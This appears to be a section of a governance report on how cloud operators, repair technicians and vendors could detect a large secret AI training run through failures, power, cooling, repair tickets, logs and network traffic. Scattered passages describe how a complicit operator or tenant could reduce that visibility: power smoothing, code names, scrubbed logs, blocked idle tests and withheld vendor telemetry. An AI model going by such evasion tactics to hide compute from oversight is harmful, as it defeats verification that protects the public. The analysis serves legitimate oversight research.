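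Kokolis and colleagues appear to have found a much higher rate, with an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a job on 1,024 GPUs. At Llama 3's rate, a job of that size would run for about 49 hours between interruptions. *TrainMover* (Lao, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Alibaba and Harvard on recovering from interruptions, repeats the 7.9-hour figure.

Most of the difference seems to come from the 7.9-hour figure, which doesn't fit the rest of the study. The larger research cluster, RSC-1, had 6.50 failures per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, a job on 1,024 GPUs would run for about 29 hours between failures. The smaller cluster, RSC-2, had a rate of 2.34, which gives 80 hours. The study also projects 1.8 hours between failures at 16,384 GPUs, which agrees with the rate of 6.50. Scaling up from 7.9 hours would give about 30 minutes. A few jobs that failed repeatedly may explain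 the low figure. Kokolis and colleagues mention a 1,024-GPU job that the scheduler restarted 35 times.

| Job or cluster | Accelerators | Failures per 1,000 servers a day | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 | 3.8 | All unexpected interruptions |
| Meta's later job, Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 | 2.3 | Interruptions to one recurring job |
| RSC-1, Kokolis and colleagues | About 16,000 | 6.5 | Failed servers and job failures linked to hardware |
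| RSC-2, Kokolis and colleagues | About 8,000 | 2.3 | The same |
| ByteDance's three-month job, Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | At least 1.4 | Resolved incidents, without deliberate changes |
| ByteDance's one-month job, Wan and colleagues | 9,600 | At least 2.6 | The same |

RSC-1's failure rate still stands out as high, and the gap is wider than the table suggests because RSC-1's figure leaves out most software bugs. Counting only hardware, Llama 3 had about 3.0 failures per 1,000 servers a day, less than half of RSC-1's rate. The research clusters used A100s, and Lao and colleagues cite a finding that H100s run twice as long between failures. That would nearly account for the gap, but RSC-2 also used A100s and had a lower failure rate than Llama 3. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that the clusters' workloads explain the difference, since RSC-1 trained language models and RSC-2 mostly ran vision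 research. Staff replaced GPUs about three times as often on RSC-1.

### When a fault needs a person

The job broke down eight times a day, but Meta says that its staff had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days. Software handled everything else. More than three people probably noticed something, though, because someone still has to repair the broken machine, and that can happen long after the job is running again.

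An automatic restart doesn't require anyone to act, though an engineer may see an alert or read about it in a log the next morning. Lao and colleagues obtained timings from one of the largest cloud providers for a job on 8,192 GPUs. On average, the software took half a minute to stop the job, a minute and a half to find replacement machines, and about four and a half minutes to restart the job.

Software can also remove a machine from service. On Meta's research clusters, a program checks every server every five minutes. If it finds a serious fault, such as a GPU that no longer responds, the scheduler immediately removes the server and restarts its jobs elsewhere. For a milder fault, the scheduler removes the server after its current job finishes. A removed server stays out of use until it passes all the checks.

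ByteDance's system goes further, because it also deals with faults that have no obvious source. Wan and colleagues describe roughly this sequence:

1. It checks the network, GPUs and operating system every few seconds and removes a machine that is clearly broken.
2. If the cause is unclear, it stops the job and runs tests on the machines.
3. If they all pass, it assumes that the fault was temporary and tries again.
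4. If the job still fails, it goes back to an earlier version of the training code.
5. As a last resort, it runs a smaller version of the job on separate groups of machines, then regroups them and runs it again. The faulty machine is the one that was in a failing group both times.

Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs each, removing a machine straight away solved about 33% of failures, retrying solved 23%, and going back to older code solved 9%. Only about 1% needed the regrouping test. For some of the other failures, the software compares what the machines are doing and removes every machine in a suspicious group. A group might have eight machines, of which one or two are faulty, so repair staff may receive several healthy machines for each broken one.

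Physical repairs do need a person to go to the rack and replace a part or a cable. If every hardware-linked interruption of Llama 3 training had led to a repair, technicians would have made about six a day. The true number was probably lower, because a reset clears some faults and one bad server can cause several interruptions. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI clusters. If those rates refer to the share of servers that fail, a cluster the size of Llama 3's would have one to three server failures a day, and the 38,000-chip job would have three to eight.

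The interruptions Meta recorded while training Llama 3 would keep a repair team busy, but the team would have much the same work if the cluster were running a chatbot instead.

Returning a part to the manufacturer involves more people, including whoever packs it, whoever handles the warranty and the manufacturer's own staff. *ReviveMoE* notes that many of IBM's failures needed repair by the vendor. Suppliers sometimes help with diagnosis too. Kokolis and colleagues thank Nvidia teams in Israel for helping them sort out failures and slow networks at scale. An engineer at the supplier may therefore know more about how a cluster is being used than a technician in the building.

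The faults that take up engineers' time are mostly those that give no clear error. ByteDance's engineers once spent more than an hour and a half working out why a job had frozen, and more than eight hours running tests to find a GPU that was giving wrong answers. Engineers also matter more when equipment is new. Wan and colleagues say that diagnostic tools tend to lag behind new chips. When Meta was first setting up RSC-1, it lost between 50% and 75% of the network's capacity at times. More engineers probably know about a cluster in its first few months than after a year of steady running.

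On a shared cluster, a failing job can also repeatedly disrupt other users' work. The job that restarted 35 times on Meta's research cluster displaced other jobs 548 times, on machines with more than 7,000 GPUs in total. An operator that wanted to avoid drawing attention to a training job would do better to run it on a separate cluster with its own spare machines.

Spare machines can also attract attention, mainly from capacity planners. Lao and colleagues report that Alibaba keeps 6% of its GPUs in reserve. At that rate, the 38,000-chip job would have about 2,300 spare chips. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in a cluster of 24,000, though it could use the remaining 8,000 for other work.

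All of these companies ran their own jobs on their own machines. Meta's engineers could read the training logs, inspect the model and change the scheduler, so the Llama 3 record shows what goes wrong in a large job rather than what a cloud provider would see of it. For instance, a provider would have little direct evidence of the 54 software bugs beyond a drop in activity. It might learn of a broken GPU from its own equipment or from a customer's complaint. Meta's experience is fairly encouraging for an operator that trains a model in secret, because good software can leave most of the repair staff with only a list of broken parts, and only a small group of engineers has to understand the job.

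### Power swings and hot afternoons

Facility staff can notice an interruption without knowing its cause. When a training job stops, starts or waits for a checkpoint, thousands of GPUs change their power use together. Meta reported that this could instantly shift a data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts, stretching the limits of the power grid.

The figure is only just plausible for a job of this size. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so Llama 3's 16,384 chips could use about 11.5 megawatts. With the rest of each server and the cooling included, at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, the total is about 23 megawatts. A real swing would be smaller, because idle machines still draw some power and cooling doesn't stop at once. But Meta was writing about tens of thousands of GPUs, and its full cluster of 24,000 could use about 34 megawatts on the same assumption.

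Anyone watching the building's power meters would likely notice a swing that large. If the load drops several times a day at irregular intervals and comes back a few minutes later, a facility engineer could reasonably suspect that one very large job keeps stopping and restarting. The pattern would be much weaker in a building full of unrelated jobs, where one tenant's pause barely changes the total. The electricity company might also see it, which matters if the operator's staff have agreed to keep quiet.

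Operators have good engineering reasons to remove these swings. By 2026 Meta had added what Salpekar and colleagues call a power smoother, which prevents abrupt changes in consumption. It switched on when all 98,000 GPUs stalled in their test and delayed the restart by 45 seconds, a delay the team later found a way to avoid. A smoother makes the stops and starts less obvious, but it doesn't hide how much power the building uses. A complicit operator could install one for the same stated reason as Meta, and facility staff would have no cause to think it odd.

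Meta also noticed that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, because higher midday temperatures affected how the GPUs adjust their voltage and clock speed. An engineer watching the job's throughput could see this daily variation, but a change this small would be easy to overlook in a building's power readings and would not affect a bill based on machine-hours.

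## Health monitoring and repairs on machines the operator cannot log into

A cloud provider deals with the same faults as Meta, but it often has no right to log in to the machines it rents out. It learns of a broken GPU from monitoring software that the tenant lets it run, from the tenant's report, or from equipment outside the tenant's system.

The tenant can't see everything either. In *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026), Hoffman and Smith, two Nvidia engineers who run GPUs on other companies' clouds, complained that cloud providers market their machines as uniform, although the hardware varies and tenants can't see what state it is in. They also noted that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day. At the rate of Llama 3's training, 10,000 chips would cause nearly five interruptions a day, so one would be a fairly good record.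 Tenant and operator therefore have to talk often. Smith's job includes liaising between Nvidia's engineers and the cloud providers, and each provider presumably has a counterpart who knows who the customer is.

### From an error code to a warranty return

When a GPU in a rented cluster stops responding, Nvidia's driver, the software that controls the chip, writes a numbered error called an Xid to the server's system log. Xid 79, for instance, means the server has lost its connection to the GPU. Who reads the log depends on who runs the operating system. AWS gives the tenant's virtual machine control of the GPU, so the error appears in the tenant's log, according to AWS's *How do I troubleshoot Xid errors*. On CoreWeave's managed clusters, the operator's monitoring software also picks up these errors.

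According to CoreWeave's *State transitions*, the software then labels the server as faulty and stops new work from starting on it. If the fault is clearly serious, the software immediately begins removing the tenant's programs. If the severity is unclear, it waits for running work to finish and logs the names of the programs it is waiting for. Both the tenant and CoreWeave can use these records to follow the repair.

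The tenant normally chooses those names, so a careless choice could reveal the project to anyone at CoreWeave who reads the log. This is less likely on CoreWeave's version of Slurm, where the log would probably name Slurm's own worker program instead of the training job. But that version labels each worker to show whether a job is running on it, so that repairs can wait for the job to end. If thousands of those labels changed within a minute, an engineer looking at them could reasonably conclude that one very large job had stopped.

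Once the server is free, CoreWeave removes it from the tenant's cluster and replaces it with one from a pool of tested spares. CoreWeave can add the replacement before removing the old server. Otherwise, the tenant is one server short for 20 to 40 minutes.

Once a server is under investigation or out for repair, the repair records concern CoreWeave's hardware, and CoreWeave says customers have no dealings with the server. A technician needs to know where the server is and what is wrong with it, but has no obvious need for the customer's name. If a part has to go back to the manufacturer, the warranty record would normally contain the serial number, the fault and CoreWeave's name as the buyer, so the manufacturer may not learn who was using the chip either.

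A server that returns from the manufacturer goes through the same checks as a new one. A technician inspects its cables, power connections and parts, and signs it off. Software then updates its firmware, monitors it for early faults and tests it for 24 hours. The process takes about two days. If the server fails at any point, the software takes no further action on it until a CoreWeave engineer has investigated.

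Routine test results also provide a rough record of which servers were free. CoreWeave runs a test of 20 to 30 minutes every hour on idle servers, and cancels it as soon as a customer's job needs the GPUs. If 4,800 servers on one network went weeks without a test, someone reading the results would know that a customer was keeping them all busy. A tenant could hide this by keeping a small program running on every GPU to block the tests, though CoreWeave would then see machines that were occupied but using little power.

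### What tenants report on Google Cloud, Azure and AWS

Google Cloud tenants can report a faulty machine for repair themselves. According to Google Cloud's *Report faulty host*, the tenant identifies the virtual machine, chooses a reason and adds a short description. Google takes about 10 to 12 minutes to process the report, then stops the virtual machine and begins the repair, which usually takes 3 to 14 days. Google logs each operation, and tenants with the right permissions can read the log.

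One reason a tenant can give for reporting a machine is that its GPUs are slower than the others in the cluster. Frequent reports of slow GPUs from one account would suggest that its machines are working in step, because a training job runs only as fast as its slowest chip. This evidence is weak, because a tenant might complain simply because it is paying for a fast chip. For tenants using Google's own accelerators, Google Cloud's *Report and repair faulty TPU hosts in All Capacity mode* gives slow links between chips as an example of a fault to report. Reports of slow links would be somewhat better evidence that the chips work together.

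Slow repairs also make a large customer more noticeable. Based on failure rates at IBM, the 38,000-chip job from earlier sections might lose three to eight servers a day. If each took 3 to 14 days to repair, between 9 and 112 of that customer's servers would be out of service at any time. A repair manager would almost certainly notice 112 servers, although they would be less than 3% of the cluster.

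Azure's equivalent is Guest Health Reporting. SkillsMP's *azure-node-health-report*, a third-party guide to the service based on Microsoft's documentation, lists 26 categories of report, including missing GPUs, faulty network ports and requests for a manual investigation. The tenant has to supply the name of the physical server, because Azure can't find the machine without it. The report also contains the tenant's subscription (its billing account), the name of the virtual machine and a description of the fault. The tenant can add the GPU's serial number and a link to its logs to speed up the repair.

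An Azure report can therefore link a customer's account to a particular chip. Staff who handle these reports could sort them by subscription and find hundreds from the same customer. They would then know roughly how large its cluster was, even if each technician saw only a few broken servers.

The tenant decides how much to put in the description, and it can fix some faults without telling Azure at all. Tanaka (2025), in *Building an Automated Recovery Pipeline for GPU Clusters with Slurm on Azure*, shows how this might work. Tanaka, a Microsoft engineer, wrote a sample tool that responds to a failed job in four steps:

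1. It saves a list of the machines that the job was using.
2. It tests their GPUs and network connections.
3. It restarts any machine that fails and tests it again.
4. If the machine still fails after the permitted number of restarts, it can send a report to Azure.

The report contains the machine's name, the time, the number of restarts and the test results. Tanaka explains that the job number and the name of the user who started the job stay in the tenant's records and in alerts to its own staff. A tenant using a tool like this would get its hardware repaired without telling Azure anything about the job. It would still have to report faults, or it would end up paying for a growing number of broken machines.

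Azure finds some faults itself. *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, by Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, describes a system that has searched for failing parts across Azure since 2024, with solid-state drives as one of its main targets. When it finds a failing part, Azure moves the customer's work to another server or asks the customer to do so by a deadline. The system then gives technicians a fault code and can have a spare part waiting, so they can start the repair without asking the customer what happened.

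AWS schedules a virtual machine for retirement when it detects that the underlying hardware is beyond repair, according to AWS's *Instance retirement*. It emails the address on the account in advance and sends a notice through its AWS Health service, as AWS's *Scheduled events for Amazon EC2 instances* explains. If a reseller holds the account, the email goes to the reseller, so AWS could replace the machine without ever contacting the company that was training on it.

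AWS offers closer support on its managed training clusters. AWS's *Manually replace or reboot a node* tells tenants to mark a faulty machine as failed in Slurm and request a replacement. The service waits for running jobs to finish before swapping the machine, so AWS's software must detect whether a job is running. It wouldn't necessarily detect this on a virtual machine that the tenant managed alone.

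### Measurements from outside the tenant's system

Most monitoring depends on an agent, a small program on each machine that sends readings to a central database. A tenant that rents bare metal can refuse to install one. In a 2026 conference talk, *Monitoring 18k GPUs you're not allowed to log into*, the technology consultancy Thoughtworks described its work for a cloud provider with this problem. Thoughtworks looked for signals from the GPUs, servers, network, power supply and liquid cooling that didn't require access to the customer's operating system.

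Some of these signals come from a baseboard management controller, a small computer inside the server with its own processor and usually its own network connection. It keeps working when the main system has crashed or the operator cannot log into that system. In a guide to monitoring AI clusters, Nvidia recommends using this controller to check fans, power supplies and temperatures. It recommends other tools for core activity and the network because the controller can't monitor everything.

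Readings from one controller reveal little about a job, but readings from thousands can show how many servers are working, how steadily they run and whether they all stop at once. A simultaneous stop suggests that one job was using all the servers, though a failed switch or power supply can also stop many unrelated jobs. An engineer would need to see several such stops, or rule out a shared fault, before treating this as strong evidence of a single job.

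Network switches count the data passing through each port and the errors in it. Nvidia gives the example of a training job that runs slowly for six hours, while its GPUs appear normal, because a single link has started to make too many errors. One machine keeps resending its data, and all the others wait for it. On a rented cluster, the operator's network engineers would have the switch readings needed to find the link. Once they knew that one bad link had slowed thousands of machines, they would have good reason to think the machines were training a model together.

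CoreWeave tests its fast network several times a day. If a connection doesn't match the intended layout, its software opens a ticket for a technician. The network team also inspects the network by hand once a week. These checks mostly reveal the size and layout of the cluster, which the network team already knows.

Separate staff often manage power and cooling, and sometimes they work for a separate company. Frazão and Arnaud explain in *From the Cluster to the Circuit* that Equinix, which rents out data-centre space, measures the electricity on each circuit, the temperature and humidity around the cabinets, and the condition of electrical and mechanical equipment. They say that a rack of modern GPUs can use up to 200 kilowatts, while older data centres typically supplied 10 to 20 kilowatts per rack. Facility staff would therefore be unlikely to mistake a room full of such racks for ordinary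 web servers.

Liquid cooling offers another way to estimate how hard the machines are working. The heat that the coolant carries away equals its flow multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. Take a loop in which 30 kilograms of water pass the servers each second and warm by 10 °C:

30 kg/s × 4.18 kJ/(kg·°C) × 10 °C ≈ 1,250 kW

If nearly all the servers' heat goes into the water, that is about the heat output of 120 eight-chip H100 servers at full load. A cooling engineer could work this out without access to the electricity meters. But the water warms and cools slowly, so an interruption that is obvious on a power meter may barely change the water's temperature.

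None of these measurements identifies the model or the data, and staff have to match the machines to an account to learn who is paying.

### Nitro and confidential computing

Some operators prevent their own staff from looking inside a tenant's machine. AWS, for example, runs its virtual machines on a system called Nitro, which moves networking, storage and security onto separate cards. AWS designed Nitro so that staff cannot log in to the underlying server or read a tenant's memory. Staff maintain the servers through a limited set of commands, which AWS logs.

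AWS can still detect failed hardware on Nitro machines and match it to an account, as its retirement notices show. But the tenant's operating system controls the GPU, so AWS sees detailed readings of the chip's activity only if the tenant shares them.

Confidential computing protects data in use, normally by encrypting memory and blocking outside access to the processor or GPU. It is meant to protect the tenant even if someone takes over the operator's software. On Nvidia's H100, full confidential mode also switches off the detailed performance counters that could reveal what the chip is doing.

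Azure records when unsigned software stops a confidential machine from starting, according to Microsoft's *Resource Health virtual machine Health Annotations*. Azure therefore learns something about a problem inside the machine without its staff gaining access to the tenant's data.

The table below lists the measurements that should remain available under each design, since most of them come from equipment the tenant doesn't control. The entries are inferred from how the systems work.

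| Measurement | Nitro | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Account, machines and hours | Available | Available |
| Power and coolant readings | Available | Available |
| Volume of data through switches | Available | Available |
| Server temperatures and fan speeds | Available | Probably available |
| Detailed activity of the GPU's cores | Only if the tenant shares it | Largely unavailable on the H100 |
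| Code, data and model | Unavailable | Unavailable |

Tenants often give up some of this privacy in return for better support. Azure customers can install VM Watch, a program that checks a virtual machine from the inside and sends the results to Azure. Ozturk and colleagues recommend it for one family of machines because it helps Azure predict failures.

A chip manufacturer may also receive GPU readings directly. Nvidia offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence to GPU owners, cloud operators and their tenants. An agent on each server sends readings to Nvidia, including power use, temperature, errors and how busy the GPUs are. The customer can view all its GPUs by location, so Nvidia's systems must hold enough information to count that customer's GPUs. Nvidia has published the agent's code so that customers can check what it collects.

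A complicit operator could leave Fleet Intelligence off its machines. It could also stop the manufacturer from counting its GPU failures by throwing away broken GPUs instead of returning them, though that would be expensive. Neither step would hide the job from the operator's own repair staff.

### Who can put the information together

In a typical data centre, facility staff see power use, technicians see serial numbers and support staff see the customer's name. Frazão and Arnaud say companies usually manage power and cooling data separately from computer data. The team running a cluster may not know that a circuit is close to its limit until facility staff tell them.

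Equinix sells a product that connects the two, so it has an interest in making the gap sound serious. But the product does reduce the gap by sending power and cooling readings to Nvidia's Mission Control, software that also schedules jobs and monitors GPUs. An engineer with full access to Mission Control could match a drop in power on one circuit to the job that stopped.

Operators have long combined records to find the causes of failures. In a post from about 2021, Microsoft described software that compares readings from a server, the switch in its rack and Azure's internal monitoring, then publishes the likely cause for the customer. The software combines this evidence even if no engineer reads all of it.

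Reliability engineers and support staff at an AI-only cloud are probably best placed to see the whole job. CoreWeave tells customers that its monitoring service gives them the same view of their cluster that its own staff have. This covers GPU activity, the state of each server, and storage and network traffic, including the data each machine exchanges with the internet. CoreWeave also says that dedicated teams watch the customer's whole environment. These claims are advertising, but the company would have little reason to exaggerate how closely it watches customers if they cared mainly about secrecy.

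Software that shows an engineer a broken machine can also reveal which cluster it came from. Nanos and colleagues report that CoreWeave's FleetOps and CloudOps teams use the company's systems for replacing and repairing servers. CoreWeave can also display hardware alerts next to the customer's training results in Weights & Biases. This display sends information from the operator to the tenant, but it doesn't show that CoreWeave's repair staff can read the training results.

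A complicit operator could use a code name in these systems, as it could on purchase orders, and most repairs would go on as usual.

People can also fail to notice what their own systems have recorded. *The question that stopped the meeting* (2026), published by CNCF, the foundation that looks after Kubernetes, describes an organization that had recorded each GPU's utilization every second for months. One GPU sat idle for eleven days before anyone noticed, and staff checked only after someone in a meeting about costs asked whether they were using the GPUs. The teams using the machines weren't allowed to access the central database, and the infrastructure team that owned it hadn't spotted the problem.

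Monitoring staff mostly look at what their alerts flag. Nvidia advises operators to keep the number of alerts small and give each one an owner and a specific response, such as replacing a cable or taking a server out of use. A large training job that is running normally needs no repair, so it would not set off any of these alerts, even though 38,000 busy GPUs are much harder to miss than a single idle one.

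## How cloud platforms diagnose training jobs they do not own

When a job keeps failing and engineers can't find the cause from hardware alarms, the operator's engineers have to examine the job itself. Engineers at several Chinese companies have described in detail how they do this. Some read logs that the customer sends them. Others have written software that can use network traffic to identify which machines are training a model together and how they divide the work.

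### 428 requests for help

In *L4*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 428 reports of failed training jobs on a large cloud platform between May 2023 and April 2024. They call it Platform-X and don't name its owner, but it is very probably Huawei, because several of them work at Huawei Cloud and many of the error messages they discuss come from Huawei's support pages. The platform serves hundreds of internal users and partner companies. The jobs in the study averaged 941 accelerators, and the models averaged 72.8 billion weights.

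Users submit the reports themselves. They describe the job, its hardware and software, and what went wrong, and upload monitoring data, most often the training logs. The platform assigns the report to a site reliability engineer, who reads the logs, questions the user and other teams, and recommends a fix. After the user restarts the job, the engineer adds the cause to the report and files it for future reference.

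About 74% of the failures happened during the repeated training steps. The job crashed in 57.5% of all cases, and froze, slowed down or otherwise misbehaved in 16.6%. Another 21.3% failed before training began, for example because two pieces of software were incompatible.

Each accelerator's process writes its own log, with messages from the training program, the framework (the general-purpose software the program is built on), the hardware and the platform. A message might report a memory error, a failed network port or a checkpoint that would not load. The logs of a failed job averaged about 17 gigabytes. Engineers needed them in 89.9% of cases. The logs alone were enough in 53.9%, and in another 36% engineers also used data such as GPU utilization, lost network packets and disk activity.

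Engineers diagnosing a failed job have to read ordinary progress messages as well as those labeled as errors. In a sample of 100 failures, only 55% of the useful messages carried an error label, and many messages with that label had nothing to do with the failure. Diagnosis took 34.7 hours on average, though this probably includes time spent waiting for replies.

By the end of the diagnosis, the engineer knows that the job is training, how many machines it uses, which framework it runs on and how far it has got. Jiang and colleagues also calculated the average model size and listed model families that users had trained, such as Llama, so the platform's records must have included these details for many of the jobs. Training programs usually print the loss, a measure of the model's error, which would let the engineer follow its progress. A log can also contain file names and settings that hint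 at what the model is for, so it falls between usage records and customer content.

Storage staff may also notice a training job from the files it writes. Users of Platform-X typically keep their data on the platform's remote storage, where the job saves its checkpoints. Models, datasets and checkpoints often exceed hundreds of gigabytes. A tenant that writes files of this size at regular intervals is probably training a model, because there is little reason to save a finished model repeatedly.

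These engineers spent far longer on each failure than Meta's did during the Llama 3 run, when software handled almost everything. One reason is that the study includes only failures that users reported, and users normally try to fix problems themselves first. The 428 reports, excluding duplicates, average just over one a day on a platform that runs hundreds of training jobs daily. An experienced tenant could probably go for weeks without asking for help, and it could remove sensitive names from its logs before sending them.

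Besides the operator's engineers, a group of five engineers and PhD students read and classified all 428 reports, and sometimes contacted the people who had submitted them. If some of the students were outside the company, people who didn't work there had seen details of its users' jobs.

Since June 2024 the platform has used software called L4 to automate some of the log reading. It first removes messages that also appear in the logs of earlier successful jobs with the same settings. It then looks for machines whose logs differ from the others, and for training steps that differ from the steps before them. In one case, a job on 4,096 accelerators failed after 20 hours and left 71 gigabytes of logs. L4 picked out eight machines, and engineers found a faulty accelerator in one of them.

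The first of those steps matters for secrecy because the platform keeps logs from successful jobs. Users often try a configuration on a few machines before scaling it up, so an engineer investigating a large failure could have a record of the smaller trials that preceded it.

Teams investigating the same fault look at different things. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 128-machine job at ByteDance that ran slowly for 40 minutes because of a bad connection inside one machine. The engineer in charge checked the model, the framework and how the job was divided. The network team examined traffic and lost packets, and the storage and hardware teams looked at disks, GPUs and machine scheduling. Only the engineer in charge needed to know much about the model. ByteDance has since automated the search for the faulty machine by comparing readings taken from every machine each second.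 The search takes 3.6 seconds on average.

### Alibaba's attempts to leave customers' code alone

Alibaba Cloud rents machines to outside companies, so its engineers have less freedom than ByteDance's. Dong, Qian and colleagues (2025) write in *Evolution of Aegis* that no customer is willing to let a provider monitor or change its code. When a diagnostic tool requires such a change, negotiations between Alibaba's sales staff and the customer become the main cause of delay. If the customer refuses, both the sales staff and the engineers learn that it is training something it wants to protect, but so many customers refuse that this would hardly stand out.

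An earlier Alibaba system shows what an operator could learn with more cooperation. *Unicron* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that 43.4% of the top 5% most resource-intensive tasks on Alibaba Cloud ended abnormally. In one training run on 256 GPUs, recovering from a temporary fault took 68 minutes. The job hung for 30 minutes before it timed out, then took 9 minutes to resubmit, 14 to set up the machines and 15 to repeat lost work.

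Unicron speeds up failure detection by putting an agent on every machine. The agent watches the process on each GPU and times every training step. If a step takes more than three times the average time, Unicron treats the job as having failed. A central program collects the agents' reports and keeps track of every job in the cluster. An operator running Unicron would have a continuous record of each job's size and step times, which is ample evidence of training.

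Unicron is built into Megatron, Nvidia's framework for training large language models, so the customer has to use a compatible setup. Tao He and colleagues tested it on 128 GPUs. Unicron is therefore better evidence of what a managed service could record than of what Alibaba knew about its largest customers.

Aegis asks less of the customer. Its first version combines the training log with error messages from the operating system, network cards and switches. When a job fails, it works roughly as follows:

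1. If a machine reports a fault that is known to stop jobs, such as a missing GPU, Aegis removes the machine and restarts the job.
2. If just two machines report broken connections, it removes both.
3. If more machines report them, it looks for one GPU that all the broken connections have in common.
4. If there isn't one, it checks the network and the job's configuration.
5. If it still can't find the cause, it takes every machine in the job out of service for testing.

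In the last step, each machine tests itself. If they all pass, engineers try to reproduce the failure by training a well-known model on the machines. They may have to go through several kinds of model before one fails in the same way as the customer's job, and the kind that does could tell them something about the customer's model. For example, if only a mixture-of-experts model (which uses different parts of itself for different inputs) reproduces the failure, the customer may be training one too. Dong and colleagues use the method to find faults and don't mention using it to identify models.

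A few failures didn't appear with any of the standard models. Alibaba's engineers then had to work closely with the customer to reproduce the problem in the real job, and presumably learned much more about that job.

For the second version, Alibaba modified the communication library, the software that GPUs use to exchange results. The common training frameworks treat this library as a separate component, so Alibaba can replace it without changing the customer's model code. The new library counts how many exchanges each GPU has started, how many transfers it has requested and how many have finished. If 999 GPUs have started their 5,001st exchange and one is still on its 5,000th, that GPU probably failed during its calculations. If all 1,000 have started but one GPU's transfers haven't finished, the engineers check its network connections.

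With the new library, Aegis could diagnose nearly 100% of failures without taking machines out of service, up from 77%. These results come from an in-house training project because Alibaba considers its customers' figures confidential, so the improvement for customers could be smaller. Customers also bring their own software, and Alibaba has to supply a matching version of the library for each release they use. A customer who wanted to reveal as little as possible could presumably insist on using the ordinary library.

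Aegis also compares more than 20 measurements across machines to find out why a job is slow. One is the number of calculations per second completed by each GPU's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the calculations in training. This measurement would give a closer estimate of the job's size than its bills would.

Dong and colleagues report that over 73% of failures happened during start-up, compared with 21.3% in the L4 study. (Their wording could also mean 73% of all tasks, which seems too high.) The figures may differ because users retry jobs that won't start and ask for help only when they have lost days of training. If so, the L4 study's figure of 74% for failures during the training steps is too high for failures overall, but it is still a reasonable guide to the failures that engineers investigate.

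Hardware doesn't cause most slow jobs either. In *EROICA*, Guan, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied performance problems on 100,000 GPUs over nine months. GPUs, the network and other hardware caused about 44% of them. To diagnose the rest, an engineer sometimes has to examine the customer's own code.

A company that trains its own models can modify the software its jobs use without having to work around a customer. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how ByteDance modified its communication library to follow pieces of data of only a few megabytes through each GPU and network card.

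### Dividing a model among 16 machines

Training produces quite different network traffic from ordinary cloud computing. In @Scale's *Alibaba HPN*, a summary of a conference talk, Alibaba's engineers say that ordinary cloud customers generate millions of small data flows (for example, below 10 gigabits per second). Training generates a few large flows on each machine, in regular bursts that can reach 400 gigabits per second.

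The pattern of these bursts depends on how the engineers have divided the model. For example, a job might use 128 GPUs, eight on each of 16 machines, to train a model that is too big for one machine. The engineers split the model's layers equally into four stages, put each stage on its own machine, and make four copies of this arrangement.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
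| Copy A | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
| Copy B | Machine 5 | Machine 6 | Machine 7 | Machine 8 |
| Copy C | Machine 9 | Machine 10 | Machine 11 | Machine 12 |
| Copy D | Machine 13 | Machine 14 | Machine 15 | Machine 16 |

This job uses three kinds of parallelism:

- In **tensor parallelism**, several GPUs share the calculations within each layer. Here the eight GPUs in a machine do this. They exchange so much data that engineers usually keep the traffic inside the machine, where the network switches can't detect it.
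- In **pipeline parallelism**, each machine works on one stage and passes its results to the next. Machine 1 sends data to machine 2, which sends data to machine 3, and so on. Corrections to the model then travel back the other way. The training data arrives in small batches, so these transfers happen many times in each step.
- In **data parallelism**, each copy of the model trains on different data. At the end of the step, machines holding the same stage combine their corrections so that the copies stay identical. Machines 1, 5, 9 and 13 form one such group. These transfers are much larger.

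Most pairs of machines, such as machines 1 and 7, never need to exchange data directly, so an operator can infer the table from the pattern of traffic.

### LLMPrism: from traffic records to training steps

*LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes software that diagnoses customers' training jobs on Platform-X, where it has run since October 2024. The platform's reliability engineers know which machines a tenant has rented but not how many jobs it is running on them or which machines each job uses. The software uses records from the network switches, which copy part of each packet to a separate server. Each record gives the time, sender, receiver, size and duration of a flow, and the switches it passed through. The software doesn't need access to the customer's machines or the contents of the data.

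LLMPrism first puts any two GPUs that exchange data in the same group, along with any others already connected to either one. In the 16-machine job, the first GPU in machine 1 communicates with the first GPUs in machines 2 and 5. Following these links eventually joins the first GPUs of all 16 machines. The second GPUs form another group, and so on, which makes eight groups of 16. The connections between groups are inside the machines and don't appear in the records. But all eight groups cover the same 16 machines, so the software merges them into one job with 128 GPUs.

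The software then finds the training steps by looking for sudden changes in the intervals between flows, which are short within a step and longer between steps.

Next, LLMPrism works out which type of parallelism the traffic between each pair of GPUs belongs to. Pipeline transfers between a pair are all the same size, whereas the larger data-parallel exchanges usually split into flows of several sizes. If a pair normally has only one size of flow per step, LLMPrism labels it as pipeline parallelism, and otherwise as data parallelism. It then corrects some mistakes using the rule that if machine 1 shares a data-parallel group with machine 5, and machine 5 with machine 9, then machines 1 and 9 must share one too.

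Finally, the software draws a timeline for each GPU. Data-parallel traffic marks the end of every step, and the gaps between transfers show roughly when the GPU was calculating. An engineer can use the timeline to find a slow step, a slow group of GPUs or a switch that is delaying the job. In one case, several switches were carrying data at 30 to 60 gigabits per second instead of the usual 100 to 180.

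The paper claims 100% accuracy in identifying jobs and their parallelism from one minute of traffic, a figure that combines two tests. In the first, LLMPrism found 19 jobs on an internal cluster of 2,880 GPUs, an average of about 150 GPUs each, and the researchers checked the result by hand with the internal tenants. The second used five 1,024-GPU jobs whose owners had provided the real settings. LLMPrism labelled 96% of the communicating pairs correctly before the last correction and 100% after it. In a separate test on another 1,024-GPU job, its timeline matched the job's own records to within 0.3%.

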